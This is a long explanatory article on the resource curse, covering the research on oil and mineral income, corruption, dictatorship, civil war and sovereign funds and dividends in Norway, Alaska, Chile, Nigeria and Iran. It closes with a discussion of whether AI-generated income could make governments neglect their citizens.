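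This money came from federal taxes, not oil, so the finding applies to any income that a local government doesn't have to raise itself. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied Brazilian oil money directly, also in 2013. Much of the oil lies offshore, so drilling has little effect on the local economies of the nearby coastal municipalities that receive the royalties. Municipalities with more oil collected more revenue and reported spending more on housing, schools, health and transport. But household surveys and official records showed that services and incomes had improved much less than the reported spending implied, if at all. Some of the money apparently went missing, although waste and inflated contracts could produce the same gap as theft.

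Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz found that offshore royalties also helped sitting mayors win the first elections after the oil boom, but this advantage later disappeared. Municipalities with more royalties hired more public employees but didn't have better schools or health care.

Sam Asher and Paul Novosad studied state legislators in India, who can influence who gets permission to mine but don't control any budget that receives mining royalties. Mining therefore gave them no extra public money to steal. All candidates must declare their wealth and any criminal charges against them. Asher and Novosad used world mineral prices, which local politics can't affect, and compared areas with different mineral deposits.

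Voters in mining areas were more likely to elect someone facing criminal charges when mineral prices rose before an election. When prices rose during a legislator's term, he gained more wealth and faced more new charges. Charges are not convictions, and a boom might give rivals more reason to make false accusations, but that would not explain why the politicians became richer.

Resources can corrupt politics in different ways in Brazil and India. A Brazilian mayor can steal from a larger budget, though publishing the accounts may make that harder. An Indian legislator can take money from mine owners who need his help, and this money never appears in the public accounts.

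### Democracies and dictators

Researchers on both sides mostly agree that oil does little political harm to a rich country that was already a democracy. Tsui found that oil discoveries had essentially no effect in democracies. Norway had been democratic for more than 70 years when it found most of its oil, and it has remained a democracy. Cassidy cites Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei, who also found that resource income makes dictatorships harsher but leaves democracies unchanged.

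Some studies find that oil helps democracies by making their governments more stable or raising their democracy scores, according to the review in *Oil discoveries and democracy*. Others find no benefit. Oil poses more risk to poorer democracies. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and he used the oil boom that followed to increase his own power.

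There is more agreement that oil helps dictators stay in power. Ross's 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, called the evidence for this robust. Scholars still disagree about whether oil makes a transition to democracy less likely or only keeps rivals from setting up dictatorships of their own. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2015), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, compared each country with itself over time. They found that more oil income lowered the risk of a takeover by rival autocrats but did not make democracy less likely. This conflicts with Andersen and Ross, who found that oil states became democracies less often after 1980.

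Wright and colleagues also found that oil income raised military spending in dictatorships, which may be what deters rivals. In *How oil helps dictatorships survive*, an article for general readers, Frantz, Geddes and Wright add that this stability may spare citizens some of the violence that often comes when one dictatorship replaces another.

*Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* uses the timing of giant oil and gas finds to estimate how they affect an autocrat's hold on power. In its model, the ruler and the opposition both buy weapons, and the opposition chooses when to attempt a coup. A discovery lets the ruler arm himself better, so the opposition waits longer. In the data, a large find reduced an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30–50%. If his risk had been 10% a year, it would fall to 5–7%, and he could expect to stay in power for another 14 to 20 years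 instead of ten.

Oil does not protect every ruler. King Idris of Libya lost power in a coup in 1969, ten years after companies found the country's first big oilfields. Muammar Gaddafi, who led the coup, then ruled for 42 years.

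## Resource wealth and armed conflict

Resource money can pay for a rebellion as well as for a dictator's army. In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, Collier and Hoeffler (2002) tested whether rebels fight because they resent the government or because they can afford to. They looked at whether a civil war began in each five-year period between 1960 and 1999 in 161 countries. Countries that exported more raw materials relative to GDP were at much greater risk. In a 2000 draft, they called these exports the "strongest single influence on the risk of conflict".

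If s is the share of primary exports in GDP, their formula changes the logarithm of the odds of war by

16.8 × s − 23.8 × s²

so the risk rises until exports reach about 35% of GDP and then falls. In an otherwise typical country, the chance that a war would start within five years was 3% when exports were 11% of GDP, and 11% when they were 39%.

### Why other researchers doubted it

Fearon (2005), in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, reran Collier and Hoeffler's calculation with the same data. The original had left out about a third of the war starts on their list, mostly because figures for earlier economic growth were missing, so it covered 52 wars. When Fearon analyzed the data by year instead of in five-year blocks, he could include 69 wars, and the link between primary commodity exports and civil war was no longer statistically significant.

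There are so few wars that a handful of countries can determine the result. Among countries with more than 12.2 million people, a war began in 5.7% of the five-year periods with low exports and 17.8% of those with high exports, but the second figure comes from only eight wars. Among countries with fewer than 3.5 million people, wars were no more common where exports were high.

The threat of war may also make a country more dependent on its resources, as it did in the invented country of Belmar. Factories and hotels close when people expect a war, while an oilfield usually keeps pumping.

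The export measure also doesn't fit the theory well. When the research came out, Collier told The New York Times that "diamonds are the guerrilla's best friend", but the export figures left out diamonds and illegal drugs. They were mainly oil and crops such as coffee, which rebels can seldom sell in large amounts because they don't control the ports and pipelines. Fearon cites a review by Ross of 13 wars in which resources were especially likely to have played a part. Ross found only one, in the Republic of Congo in 1997, where rebels helped pay for their start by selling rights to oil they had not yet captured.

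Fearon still thinks that better funding for rebels makes war more likely. He found that civil war is linked somewhat more strongly to oil than to other raw materials. He attributes this to the weak administration of oil states, which Karl also observed, and to the greater value of controlling such a state. He and David Laitin had earlier found that countries earning more than a third of their export income from fuels were about twice as likely to have a civil war start in a given year.

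### Wages and plunder

A higher price for a country's exports can make violence more or less likely. It gives armed groups more to steal, but it may also raise wages, so that fewer people want to join them. Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, use a model by Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó to show when each effect is larger. As with peaceful rent-seeking, people choose between producing and taking.

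In the model, workers can take a job or join an armed group, which steals a share S of everything the economy produces. S grows with the number of fighters, F, but each extra fighter adds less than the one before. People stop switching when both choices pay the same:

(S ÷ F) × (capital income + wages) = (1 − S) × wage

The left side is a fighter's share, and the right side is what a worker keeps after theft. "Capital income" here means what the owners of wells, machines and land earn.

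Suppose a district has 10,000 people, a yearly wage of $1,000 and $10 million of capital income, most of it from oil. Suppose too that 400 fighters can steal 2% of output, and that doubling that share takes four times as many fighters. The table shows what happens if an oil boom doubles capital income, or a coffee boom doubles the wage.

| | Before | Oil boom | Coffee boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
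| Capital income | $10m | $20m | $10m |
| Total output | $19.6m | $29.1m | $29.6m |
| Share stolen | 2% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Fighters | 400 | 900 | 225 |
| Income of a worker or fighter | $980 | $970 | $1,970 |

Both booms add about $10 million to output. After the oil boom, the first 400 fighters could take $1,480 each while workers still kept $980, so more people take up fighting. After the coffee boom, a fighter would get $1,460 and a worker $1,960, so fighters leave to pick coffee. In the full model, an oil boom also lowers wages, because industries that employ more people shrink as the oil industry expands. Lower wages make fighting even more attractive.

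The prediction is therefore that violence falls when the price of a labour-intensive good rises, and rises with the price of a capital-intensive one.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia exports both kinds of goods and had a long civil war between left-wing guerrillas, the government and right-wing paramilitaries. Armed groups recruited rural workers, and paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage. They also drilled into oil pipelines to steal the oil. In one case, six mayors in oil districts let a paramilitary group control more than half of their towns' budgets.

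Dube and Vargas (2013) followed more than 950 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005. They used changes in world prices driven by supply in other countries, which the war in Colombia could not have caused. The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. As a result, coffee-growing municipalities had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths, compared with other places. Wages and working hours also fell further there.

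Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose 14% more in oil-producing municipalities than elsewhere. Those municipalities received more revenue, and armed groups kidnapped more of their politicians and leaders. Coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil, while sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco followed that of coffee.

Satellite images showed no extra coca in coffee areas, which counts against the explanation that farmers who lost money on coffee planted coca, the raw material for cocaine, and so drew in armed groups. It is harder to tell how much violence the price changes added to Colombia as a whole. If a paramilitary unit moves from a cattle district to an oil town, the gap in violence between the two widens, but the country has no more fighters.

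### Mines in Africa

Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine!*, divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded mines and violent events in each one from 1997 to 2010. They compared squares in the same country and year, so a national election or a nationwide drought could not distort the result. When the price of a mining area's mineral rose by one standard deviation, the chance of violence there in a given year rose from 16.9% to 22.5%. They estimate that the rise in mineral prices over the period accounts for 14% to 24% of the average violence in African countries.

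These events include riots and protests as well as battles, so they are not all signs of war. But Berman and colleagues also found that rebel groups fought about three times as much elsewhere in the country after capturing a mining area. A group that can seize a mine may already be growing stronger, which could explain part of this increase. The researchers therefore also looked at the prices of minerals mined in each group's ethnic homeland, and found that the group fought more outside its homeland when those prices rose.

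The effect of prices was weaker in less corrupt countries, though democracy made little difference. The effect appeared mainly around foreign-owned mines, and was weaker where the owners came from less corrupt countries or followed standards of corporate responsibility. This fits the idea that some companies pay off armed groups. In 2003–04 the mining company AngloGold Ashanti gave money and transport to a rebel group that controlled a goldfield in Ituri, in north-eastern Congo.

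### Oil discoveries and civil war

Country-level evidence is less clear. In *Oil and Conflict*, Cotet and Tsui (2010) collected data on oil discoveries and production in more than 100 countries from 1930 to 2003. Countries with more oil reserves had more civil wars, but the link disappeared when Cotet and Tsui compared each country only with itself over time. In the published version (2013), they also used chance differences in the success of exploratory drilling, and found little robust evidence that discoveries led to political violence. They found no link between oil wealth and coup attempts either. Like Wright and colleagues, they found that oil-rich dictatorships spent more on their armies, which may deter rebels as well as rival autocrats.

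Lei and Michaels, by contrast, found in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?* that a giant discovery raised the incidence of internal armed conflict by about 5 to 8 percentage points, using data from 1946 onward. The effect was much larger in countries that had had a conflict or a coup in the previous decade.

Cotet and Tsui measured whether a civil war began, whereas Lei and Michaels measured whether any conflict was under way, including ones that had begun earlier or were too small to be called a war. Oil could therefore prolong or revive fighting in violent countries without often starting a war in peaceful ones. Country averages can also hide local effects. Nigeria's oil violence, for instance, was concentrated in the Niger Delta.

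### Two reviews of the evidence

Two meta-analyses seem to disagree. William O'Brochta (2019) pooled 69 studies and found no overall link between natural resources and conflict. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) reviewed 46 natural experiments and found that higher prices for oil and some minerals increased conflict.

The two reviews have no studies in common, because O'Brochta left out work on commodity prices. He also included studies regardless of method, while Blair and colleagues accepted only those that followed the same places over time as world prices changed. Like O'Brochta, they found no effect for all goods together, and they found effects only when they separated the goods.

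The table gives the estimated change in conflict, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation increase in price. The first column averages the studies, giving more weight to more precise ones. The second allows the true effect to differ between studies. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Goods | Weighted average | Allowing effects to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | −0.021* | −0.009 |
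| Oil and gas | +0.010* | +0.010* |
| Minerals dug by hand | +0.004* | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| All goods | −0.001 | +0.004 |

The result for oil is the most reliable. The finding that conflict falls when crop prices rise is less certain, perhaps because crops differ. In the Philippines, higher banana prices increased violence only where large plantations grew the bananas, and plantations use less labour than small farms.

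Digging for diamonds or gold by hand employs many people, so a higher price should keep them out of armed groups. But a higher price also makes these minerals more attractive to armed groups, because they are "lootable", meaning easy to seize and carry. The second effect seems slightly stronger, but this estimate depends heavily on one very precise study and is no longer statistically significant when Blair and colleagues reduce that study's weight. They found no clear effect for commercial mines, although the four estimates in that group include the African study by Berman and colleagues.

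The standardised effects look small, but price swings can be large. Blair and colleagues applied their average effect for oil to Colombia, where the oil price rose by 116% between 1998 and 2000. It implies about 16% more paramilitary attacks, while the original study of those years estimated 49% more.

### Eastern Congo

The east of the Democratic Republic of Congo produces gold, tin, tungsten and coltan, an ore of the metal tantalum, which electronics makers use in phones. Most of the mining is done by hand. Blair and colleagues quote estimates that hand miners produce about 90% of the country's mineral exports by one count, and that about 98% of the gold mined in the east is smuggled.

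The rebel group M23 captured the coltan town of Rubaya in April 2024. By the end of that year, United Nations experts estimated that it was collecting at least $800,000 a month from taxes on coltan there, and reported that traders were smuggling the ore into Rwanda. M23 took the region's two largest cities, Goma in January 2025 and Bukavu in February. It still held Rubaya in January 2026, when a mine collapsed and killed more than 200 people, according to a rebel-appointed official.

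Coltan helps to pay for M23, but that doesn't make it the cause of the war. M23 took up arms again in late 2021, more than two years before it captured Rubaya, so taxes from that town can't have paid for the start of the fighting. The sums are also modest. Shared among 8,000 fighters, $800,000 a month would be $100 each, before any spending on weapons.

The UN experts say that Rwanda's army directs M23. Rwanda denies this and says it is defending itself against the FDLR, a militia in eastern Congo whose founders included perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. M23 says it is protecting Congolese Tutsi, while Congo's government says Rwanda wants Congo's minerals. These explanations could all be true. Rwanda first invaded in 1996, when armed men responsible for the genocide were living in refugee camps near its border. So security mattered from the beginning, but mineral income may since have given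 Rwanda and the rebels a reason to stay.

Research on eastern Congo suggests that minerals affect how armed groups behave as well as how much they fight. Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra found that when the coltan price soared in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines and taxed the miners regularly. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim studied what happened after 2010, when a US law on conflict minerals discouraged companies from buying from the region and Congo's government banned mining there for six months. They found that militias that had lost their income from the mines looted civilians more often.

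Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington in June 2025 that included plans to develop the mineral trade together. Their presidents confirmed it in December. Within a week M23, which was not a party to the agreement, captured the city of Uvira, though it later said it would withdraw.

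## How oil and mineral income has been owned, saved and shared

In eastern Congo, whoever holds a mine can tax it. Where a government controls its territory, the law settles who owns the oil or ore, who collects the rent, how much the government may spend and who decides. The table compares a Nigerian savings account that failed with three arrangements that have lasted.

| | Norway | Alaska | Chile | Nigeria's excess crude account |
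|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the resource | The state | The state, for oil under state land | The state | The federal government |
| How the public gets rent | 78% tax on profits, stakes in fields, dividends from Equinor | Royalties and oil taxes | Profits of the state company Codelco, taxes on private mines | The state's share of oil, taxes and royalties |
| What the government may spend | About 3% of the fund a year, over time | Up to 5% of the fund's average value, plus oil income not saved | What it would earn at the long-run copper price | Oil income up to a price fixed in the budget |
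| Who decides | Parliament | Legislature and governor | Government, using an outside panel's price | President and state governors |

### Norway

Companies need a licence to extract Norwegian oil. They pay the ordinary company tax of 22% of profits plus a special tax that adds 56 percentage points, for a total of 78%. Since 2022 they have been able to deduct an investment from the profits subject to the special tax in the year they make it, so the state in effect pays 56% of the cost of a field and takes 56% of what it earns.

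If a company spends $100 million on a field that will earn $130 million in today's money, the special tax reduces its spending to $44 million and its earnings to $57.2 million, which is still a 30% gain. A field worth developing without the tax is therefore still worth developing with it. The state also bears much of the cost of dry holes, so the tax doesn't treat the reward for taking risks as rent.

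The state also owns direct stakes in fields, which amount to about 30% of Norway's oil and gas reserves, according to Petoro, the state company that manages them. The state pays its share of the costs and receives the same share of the income, which came to 243 billion kroner in 2025. In August 2026 Petoro valued the stakes at 1.41 trillion kroner, or $150 billion (Offshore Engineer, *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b*, 2026). The state owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor as well. In 2025 taxes were expected to provide 57% of the state's oil income, the direct stakes 36% and Equinor's dividend 5%, according to official forecasts in Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*.

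All this money goes into the sovereign wealth fund, which invests only abroad. Each year parliament withdraws enough to cover the gap between government spending and non-oil income. Under a 2001 guideline, these withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation. The Norwegian government puts that return at 3% and says withdrawals should be well below it in a normal year. The guideline is more cautious than the permanent-income rule because it ignores oil still in the ground.

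Norway's oil fund held almost 23 trillion kroner by October 2026, about 4 million for each resident (Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku*). The government plans to withdraw 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund, the same share as in 2026 (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026)). The fund pays for about 27% of the central government's budget.

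The war with Iran showed how the rule works in a boom. The government had expected 521 billion kroner of oil income in 2026, but by May its estimate had risen to 686 billion (Norwegian Ministry of Energy, *Revised national budget 2026*, 2026). If the extra 165 billion stays in the fund, it will support only about 5 billion more spending a year. The stock market now matters much more to Norway's budget than the oil price does. If the fund lost a tenth of its value, the 3% available to spend each year would fall by nearly 70 billion kroner.

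### Alaska

Alaska received about $900 million from oil leases in 1969, and legislators quickly spent the money. In 1976 voters approved a permanent fund by a margin of more than 30 points (Lester 2025, *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend*). The state constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into the fund's principal, which nobody may spend. Investment earnings go into a reserve that the legislature can spend by a simple majority. The whole fund was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026 (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*).

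Since 1982 Alaska has paid an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund to nearly everyone who has lived there for a year, including children. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the fund, wanted residents to have a personal reason to defend it from politicians. They did so in a 1999 advisory vote, when 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government.

Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so its budget fell deep into deficit when oil prices collapsed in 2014. A legal formula had set the dividend since 1983, but in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of its funding, which cut the payment to $1,022 (Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026)). State senator Bill Wielechowski sued. Courthouse News reported that he argued the dividend was not an ordinary appropriation that a governor could veto,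 but the state's supreme court sided with Walker in 2017.

The dividend has been a yearly political decision ever since. In 2018 the legislature also began using the fund's earnings for public services, capping the total draw at 5% of the fund's average value over five years. The draw for the year to June 2027 is $4.0 billion. The draw now provides about two thirds of the state's general revenue, so a bigger dividend leaves less for schools.

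In April 2026, with oil prices high, a committee of Alaska's House of Representatives proposed a dividend of about $3,800. That would have cost well over half of the draw and required the legislature to take nearly half of the state's $3 billion emergency savings. Senate leaders wanted $1,000. "We have schools that are falling apart, literally falling apart," Senator Bert Stedman said, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The state paid $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

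Cutting an equal payment works like a tax that takes the largest share of income from the poor. If a family of four loses $1,000 per person, it loses 10% of its income if it earns $40,000 and 1% if it earns $400,000. An income tax could raise the same money with less harm to poor families, but it would cost richer Alaskans more.

Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 per person (Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program with $10K payout*). Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won, plans a constitutional amendment on the fund. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, wants the amendment to reserve half of each draw for residents (Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*). At the current draw, that would be a little over $3,000 per person.

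### What the dividend has done

Alaska's yearly payments to residents do not seem to have reduced the share of people in work. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states whose employment had been similar before the payments began in 1982. Over the next 33 years, the share of Alaskans in work differed from that average by only 0.1 percentage points. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, a rise of 17%, which seems to have come mostly from married women.

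The employment estimate is imprecise, with a margin running from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3. This makes a very large fall unlikely but doesn't rule out the 1.7-point fall that studies of lottery winners imply for a dividend of this size, about $3,900 a year for an average family. Jones and Marinescu think that residents spent the money locally and so created jobs. The dividend seemed to reduce work in traded industries but not in non-traded ones, as one would expect if shops and restaurants gained customers.

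The evidence on poverty is clearer. In *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024), the economist Matthew Berman estimated that the dividend had reduced the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20–40% since 1990. Among Indigenous people in rural areas, the poverty rate fell from 28% to less than 22%. These are direct effects on income, so they don't show whether spending the same money on public services would have done more good. The effect on poverty has weakened since 2000 because the dividend has not kept up with prices.

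Inequality hardly changed. Berman found a fall of 0.02 in the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. Kozminski and Baek (2017), in *Can an oil-rich economy reduce its income inequality?*, found that larger dividends tended to go with more inequality, using yearly data from 1963 to 2012. But the formula paid more after good years on the stock market, which also enrich people who own shares. It is hard to separate the effect of the dividends from that of the stock market in the history of a single state.

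### The same rule in Chile and Nigeria

Chile's state company, Codelco, mines about a quarter of the country's copper, and private companies mine most of the rest and pay tax. Since 2001 the government has based its spending on what it would earn if copper sold at its long-run price. Suppose copper income is $20 billion at today's price but would be $10 billion at the long-run price. The government may spend only $10 billion of it and should save the rest. If a slump then cuts the income to $5 billion, the government can still spend $10 billion by using its savings.

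A finance minister who wants to spend more could claim that the long-run price is high. Chile therefore asks a panel of outside experts for their forecasts, drops the highest and the lowest, and averages the others. Frankel compared official budget forecasts in 33 countries and found them too optimistic on average, especially in booms. He credits the panel with preventing this bias in Chile's forecasts.

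The rule worked well in its first decade. Chile's government saved much of the income from the copper boom of 2006–08, despite protests, and withdrew about $9 billion in 2009 to fight the recession. But the panel decides only the price, and politicians still choose how large a deficit to run at that price. They have chosen deficits in most years since. Government debt rose from about 4% of GDP in 2007 to about 42% in 2024, and the government spent most of the stabilisation fund during the pandemic.

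Nigeria adopted a similar rule in 2004. Its budget assumed a price for oil, and income from any higher price was supposed to go into the excess crude account. The account held more than $20 billion in late 2008 and less than $4 billion by mid-2010. Some of that spending was reasonable, because oil prices had collapsed. However, oil then sold for over $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2013, and the account still held only a few billion dollars when prices fell again. By 2023 it held less than $500,000.

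In Nigeria, politicians rather than a panel set the budget's oil price. For 2013 the president proposed $75 a barrel, and legislators raised it to $79, which left more to spend. The account also had no firm legal basis. The constitution requires the federal government to share oil revenue with the states and local governments, and state governors went to court to stop it from withholding the money. A governor who agreed to save had little reason to think his state would benefit later. Tornell and Lane's voracity effect describes this problem, in which each group takes what it can before the others do.

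### Paying citizens and taxing them

A country whose politicians can't be trusted to save oil money could give it to the people instead. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian proposed in 2003 that Nigeria divide its oil revenue equally among its adults. Officials couldn't steal the money because it would never reach them, and the government would have to ask citizens for taxes to build roads.

*Oil to Cash* (2015), by Todd Moss, Caroline Lambert and Stephanie Majerowicz, develops the idea of paying oil income directly to citizens. It proposes that governments make regular, equal payments under public rules and tax them like other income. Suppose a country has 10 million adults and $1 billion of oil income. Each adult receives $100 and pays $40 of it in tax, so the government collects $400 million. Everyone then knows how much oil money there was and how much the government took.

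The tax experiments in Kananga and Blora give this idea some support, but in Blora seeing the district's accounts changed people's view of the government far more than the simulated tax did. Publishing accounts is also easier than giving away the oil money.

Collecting the $40 is a practical problem. If the government withholds it and pays out $60, people may never feel that they have paid a tax. If it pays out $100 and sends collectors afterwards, it may get little back. In Kananga, most owners did not pay even after collectors had visited them. Alaska's experience doesn't help here, because residents pay income tax on their dividends to the federal government, not the state.

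The political objection is harder to answer. The rulers who waste the most oil money also have the most to lose by giving it up. Supporters of the idea have therefore looked to new producers, where fewer people already live off the income. Guyana is one of these. In October 2024, less than a year before an election, its president promised every adult citizen 100,000 Guyanese dollars (about $480). A payment that a president can grant at will lets him buy support and does not limit his power.

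Poor countries also need things that families can't buy. A household with an extra $60 can buy food or a school uniform, but not a power line. If public investment earns 10% a year, as in Collier and colleagues' argument for building at home, spending on power lines may do more good in the long run than handing out cash. If officials steal half the money, the return falls to 5%, and the case for cash gets stronger. Paul Segal estimated in 2011 that paying out resource rents equally in every developing country would roughly halve the number of people living on less than a dollar a day. His estimate doesn't account for the clinics and schools that the rents already pay for.

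### Iran's cash payments

Iran had long shared its oil wealth by selling fuel cheaply, which gave the most to people who drove the most. In December 2010 the government quadrupled the price of rationed petrol, raised other energy prices and began paying 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for each person. The payments covered more than 70 million people. Matthew Berman (2018) puts the payment at 29% of the median family's income.

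Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei later found no sign that the payments made Iranians work less, and women and self-employed men may have worked more. But the payments soon lost their value. The government paid out more than it gained from higher energy prices, funding part of the payments by borrowing from the central bank, and foreign sanctions helped drive down the rial. By 2022 the same 455,000 rials bought less than $2.

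Iran's cash payments showed that a government can pay almost everyone, and that a payment fixed in the national currency loses value when the currency does. They did not test whether cash makes rulers more accountable, because the government kept its oil revenue and did not tax the payments.

### Private owners and published accounts

Another way to keep rent out of officials' hands is to let private companies own the oil. *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), by Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, compares the choices five former Soviet republics made in the 1990s. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept control of their oil and gas, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan relied heavily on foreign companies, and Russia sold much of its oil industry to Russian businessmen.

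Jones Luong and Weinthal argue that officials who run an oil company have little need for clear tax rules, since they can move the money around informally. Private domestic owners want to know what they will owe, and the government wants to know what it will receive, so both gain from a written code. Russia did reform its tax system around 2000 and set up a stabilisation fund in 2004.

Yet from 2003 the Russian government broke up Yukos, then one of the country's largest private oil companies, and a state company took over its main assets. The tax code did not protect the owners from officials, who used tax claims to ruin them. Five countries are also too few to separate the effects of ownership from those of the politics behind it, because a ruler who keeps all the oil was probably powerful already. Norway shows that state ownership can work well, though it had strong institutions before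 it found oil. Andersen and Ross found that oil harmed democracy mainly after governments took control of it, which fits the argument better.

Governments can also publish what they receive from oil and mining companies without changing who owns the resources. More than 50 countries have joined the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which began in 2003. Companies report what they paid, governments report what they received, and an independent administrator compares the two. Research is divided on whether joining reduces corruption. Elissaios Papyrakis and colleagues found in 2017 that membership weakened the link between mineral wealth and corruption, while Elizabeth Kasekende and colleagues found in 2016 that it did not reduce corruption. Governments choose whether to join, so members may differ from other countries in ways that these studies do not account for.

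After the discovery of gas in northern Mozambique, Alex Armand and colleagues ran an experiment in about 200 communities. They chose at random which communities to tell about the coming income, and whether to tell only local leaders or ordinary residents too. When only leaders were told, they diverted more public resources to themselves. When residents were told too, people became more active in local affairs and there was less violence. Publishing accounts may therefore do little good if only officials read them.

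### Do funds make governments careful?

A savings fund's success is weak evidence that the fund helped, because governments that save are more likely to set one up. In 2001 Jeffrey Davis and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund compared resource exporters with and without funds. In some of the countries with funds, spending followed resource income less closely, but this had often been true before the fund existed. The researchers concluded that careful governments tended to create funds, rather than becoming careful because of them.

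Naotaka Sugawara, also at the Fund, found a more favourable result in 2014 using data on 68 resource-rich countries from 1988 to 2012. Government spending was about 13% less volatile in countries with stabilisation funds, even after allowing for the quality of their political institutions. Such controls can't fully account for differences in governments' willingness to save.

Norway's history suggests that rules can help even a country with good institutions. Norway was an honest and competent democracy in the 1970s, yet it spent oil money before earning it and suffered badly when prices collapsed in 1986. Parliament created the fund in 1990, but the government had no surplus to put into it until 1996, and the spending guideline came in 2001. By then politicians had learned from their earlier mistake, and they might have become more careful even without the fund. But the guideline, set at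 4% and lowered to 3% in 2017, gave voters a number they could use to judge each budget.

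## Whether income from AI would act like income from oil

Norway's oil fund pays for about a quarter of the central government's budget. Most of the rest comes from taxes, so the government still needs Norwegians to work, earn and spend. Some writers on AI think governments could stop needing their people in this way.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that income from AI would act like income from oil in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly every job better and more cheaply than a person. Companies that keep human workers lose business to companies that don't, so people lose their wages and governments lose the taxes on them. Governments then depend on taxes from the companies that make and use AI. Drago and Laine think states and large companies look after ordinary people because people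 earn them money or can threaten their power. Once people earn them nothing, states and companies get no return from providing schools, good salaries and unemployment benefits, and people without an income are poorly placed to demand these things.

They expect this curse to be stronger than the one in oil states. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. Its oil may also run out or lose its buyers, which gives it a reason to develop other industries and the people who would work in them. They write that AI will not run out.

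*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument about states. Governments have needed their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and write and apply the law. As AI takes over these roles, a government has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues don't expect the government to neglect them straight away. They describe a state with less crime, more revenue and better public services, whose citizens still vote but have little influence over what it does.

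### Two kinds of oil state

Some oil states have neglected their people, while others have been generous. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

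*Position*, which wrongly described most Omanis and Saudis as living in abject poverty, could fairly have used Equatorial Guinea as its warning about AI.

Drago and Laine make looser comparisons of their own. They list Norway among states that get most of their earnings from resources, yet they put oil at about 30% of Norway's state revenue. They also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo's $24 trillion of untapped minerals as a sign of what its people have missed. But unmined ore earns nothing, and Congo's government can barely tax the hand miners who dig much of the country's ore.

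Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generous welfare to the threat of revolt. Its sultan came to power during a communist-backed rebellion in the south, and welfare was a way to keep his throne. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an autocrat made rich by AI. They argue that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless.

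### The return on schooling

AI that replaces workers is more dangerous than oil in one respect. It reduces the tax revenue that schools generate, which gives a ruler a reason to neglect them. Oil alone doesn't change that revenue, so rentier theory needs a further premise to explain why a ruler with oil income would neglect schools. If AI did most of the work that graduates trained for, $1 spent on schools might raise their earnings by $2 instead of $5. At a 30% tax rate, the ruler would get back 60 cents instead of $1.50.

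AI that replaces only some workers may raise wages. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model the 27 countries of the European Union as economies in which production takes many different tasks. Machines take over some of these tasks, at first saving 20% of the cost of each. In the model, companies invest more and still need people for the remaining tasks, so wages rise even though workers get a smaller share of total income.

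The table shows a simplified version that leaves out the public sector. Machines start out doing 40% of the tasks and take over another 5%. The tax rates are invented, but they are higher for wages than for profits, as in most European countries.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 111.3 |
| Wages | 60 | 61.2 |
| Income of the owners of capital | 40 | 50.1 |
| Tax receipts (40% of wages, 20% of capital income) | 32 | 34.5 |
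| Cost of public services, if they grow with output | 32 | 35.6 |

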